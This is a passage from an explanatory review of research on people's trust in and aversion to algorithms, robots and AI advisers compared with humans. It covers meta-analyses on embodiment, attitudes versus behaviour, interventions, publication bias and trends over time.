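Three earlier experiments by the same team, in which each participant read about only one decision-maker, gave similar results. The researchers ran 18 tests of whether the effects of control or expected benefits depended on whether the decision-maker was human. Only one was statistically significant, which is about what chance would produce. In that test, people without control accepted the human more readily than the algorithm, while people with control accepted both about equally.

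These experiments show little sign that people object more to giving up control to a machine than to giving up the same amount to a person. A stop button in driverless cars could therefore remove any part of the trust gap that comes from passengers having less control than in a taxi.

### Robots and software

The meta-analyses disagree on whether people respond worse to a machine with a body. Zehnle and colleagues found an average effect of −0.83 for robots, compared with between −0.17 and −0.24 for algorithms, assistants and other AI systems. At −0.83, a randomly chosen rating of a human would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of a robot about 72% of the time. But Qin and colleagues found that people's preference for AI was stronger for robots than for intangible algorithms.

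Only 13 of the 440 effects in the first analysis involved robots, so a few unusual experiments could have had a large influence. The tasks may also have differed. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) gives restaurant service robots as an example of the tangible machines that people like. Someone could be happy for a robot to serve food but object to one performing surgery, and neither reaction would show much about the effect of having a body.

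Zhou and colleagues found a larger gap in perceived competence for physical machines (−0.67) than for virtual ones (−0.23), even though the machines performed as well as the humans. The gap was also larger when people met face to face (−0.71) than through a computer (−0.28), and when the human and the machine looked different (−0.61) than when they looked alike (−0.17). A physical robot usually meets people face to face and looks unlike a person, so these may be largely the same result.

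More human-like machines do not clearly close the gap. In the data from Zehnle and colleagues, the average gap was −0.07 for human-like AI and −0.23 for other AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Peng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI aversion in tourism*, found stronger aversion to AI that was embodied or highly human-like.

Embodiment differs between studies in all of these comparisons. Holbrook and colleagues varied it within their drone experiment, but they had no human adviser, so they could not test whether a body changes the gap in trust between machines and people.

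### Attitudes, choices and following advice

Researchers who measure behaviour might find a smaller gap than those who ask for opinions, because people can easily express a dislike that doesn't affect what they do. Zhou and colleagues found averages of −0.02 for trust shown in behaviour and −0.11 for self-reported trust, but these are close together and come from partly different studies. In the data from Zehnle and colleagues, effects averaged −0.14 in studies that measured behaviour and −0.23 in the others, a difference that could also be due to chance.

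Qin and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with a stronger preference for AI in attitudes than in behaviour. The findings may differ partly because "behaviour" covers both choosing an adviser and following one. In the investment experiments with real incentives, most people preferred a human adviser but gave human and AI advice about equal weight. A meta-analysis could count the same participants as averse to AI or neutral, depending on which decision it included.

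Both teams found that people responded less favourably to AI when the same person evaluated both the human and the machine than when separate groups evaluated each one. In the analysis by Zehnle and colleagues, the average effect was −0.38 in the first kind of experiment and −0.19 in the second. A direct comparison may draw attention to differences that people would otherwise ignore, or it may lead them to give the answer they think a reasonable person would give.

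In the meta-analysis described by the American Marketing Association, people who had to decide whether to accept a recommendation generally preferred human advice, while those who only evaluated its content showed no significant preference. For example, people were more likely to adopt a health plan recommended by a human, but rated AI-generated plans just as highly when they didn't have to follow them.

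This makes sense if people care about more than the quality of the advice. A patient may think two treatment plans are equally good but want a doctor who will answer questions if something goes wrong. But the distinction again appears to come from comparing different groups of studies, and evaluating content is a different task from choosing a treatment. A cleaner test would use the same advice throughout, labeled as coming from a human or a machine, and randomly assign some people to act on it and others only to judge it.

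Zhou and colleagues' results make it unlikely that having to act always produces a strong preference for humans. Besides trust in behaviour, they pooled studies of what they call social alignment, which includes taking a partner's advice and matching a partner's movements, and found an average effect of −0.004. They required the human and the machine to perform equally well, which may explain the difference, because people have better reason to prefer human advice when the human is more competent.

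### Interventions against aversion

Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, pooled 89 effects from 32 experiments that tried to reduce algorithm aversion. On average, the interventions reduced aversion, with an effect of 0.23. Interventions aimed at the context had a larger effect, 0.55, than those aimed at the person or the algorithm. Promising changes to the context include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms.

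Suppose half of a group would use an algorithm without any intervention, and their willingness to use it follows a bell curve. An effect of 0.23 would raise the share to about 59%, and an effect of 0.55 to about 71%. The larger increase is similar to what Dietvorst and colleagues achieved by letting people adjust a model's forecasts slightly.

Experiments tested the interventions, but the ranking of the three kinds comes from comparing different studies. Changes to the context may look best partly because researchers tried them on easier tasks or on people who were already less opposed to algorithms.

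Another intervention addresses the belief that machines can't learn from their mistakes. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) reports five studies of financial and healthcare tasks, with 1,167 participants and real incentives. People used algorithms more when a label described them as learning, meaning that their predictions became more precise over time.

Using an algorithm more is an improvement only if the algorithm is reliable enough to justify it. Labelling a system as "learning" when it never improves would lead people to trust it too much. An intervention could also increase trust in machines without narrowing the gap between trust in machines and trust in humans. For example, people who hear that 90% of previous clients found an adviser useful will probably rely on that adviser more, whether it is a machine or a human. To measure the effect on the gap, researchers would have to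 give the same information about both kinds of adviser.

### Publication bias, imagined scenarios and older machines

If journals prefer striking results, a meta-analysis of published studies will exaggerate them. The bias could go in either direction here, because aversion and appreciation are both interesting findings. Suppose people on average trust humans and machines equally, but journals publish only experiments that happen to find a gap larger than 0.3 either way. The pooled average would still be about zero, but the published results would look sharply divided.

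Qin and colleagues found some signs of publication bias. Among tasks that seemed to need personal treatment, published effects were 0.82 more favourable to AI than unpublished ones where AI seemed capable, and 0.83 less favourable where it seemed less capable. Their other tests for bias gave mixed results. Zhou and colleagues found little sign of publication bias in their data.

About 90% of the effects collected by Zehnle and colleagues also came from people reading text-only descriptions of situations, 95% came from studies done outside the field, and 88% involved no real incentives. The team concludes that effects shrink as studies become more realistic, but the separate comparisons give this only modest support. The average effect was slightly closer to zero with real incentives (−0.16) than without them (−0.22), but slightly further from zero in field studies (−0.25) than in other studies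 (−0.21), and chance could explain both differences.

Zhou and colleagues found that imagining an interaction had a much larger effect on some judgements. People who imagined an interaction rated machines well below humans on qualities such as empathy and attention to their needs (−0.71), but the difference disappeared when people actually interacted (0.08). People also assigned machines less responsibility than humans in imagined interactions, but not clearly in real ones. These are not measures of trust, and the imagined and real interactions came from different studies. Still, the results are a reason for caution about surveys on machines that respondents have never encountered.

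The machines in these studies are old by the standards of 2026. The Zehnle analysis covers experiments that appeared between 2002 and 2023, and the Qin analysis covers 2000 to 2022. Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to machines had become more favourable, with an average of −0.42 for 2015 to 2019 and −0.12 from 2020 onwards. In the later period, judgements of competence no longer favoured humans (0.02), but behavioural responses still did (−0.19).

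Some of this change may come from researchers studying different tasks, since no one followed the same people over time. Newer chatbots have probably changed opinions further. In the 2026 donation experiment by Maier and colleagues, for example, people rated a chatbot as more trustworthy than a human stranger.

The 2026 meta-analysis by Peng and colleagues still found aversion to AI in tourism, particularly when the stakes were high. The aversion was weaker in standardised hotels and could reverse in very embarrassing situations, where people may be glad that a machine won't judge them. Older people and women were more resistant, whereas Zehnle and colleagues had found no clear effect of age or sex across consumer studies. Not every kind of machine has gained acceptance over time; American drivers, for example, have become more uncomfortable with robotaxis.
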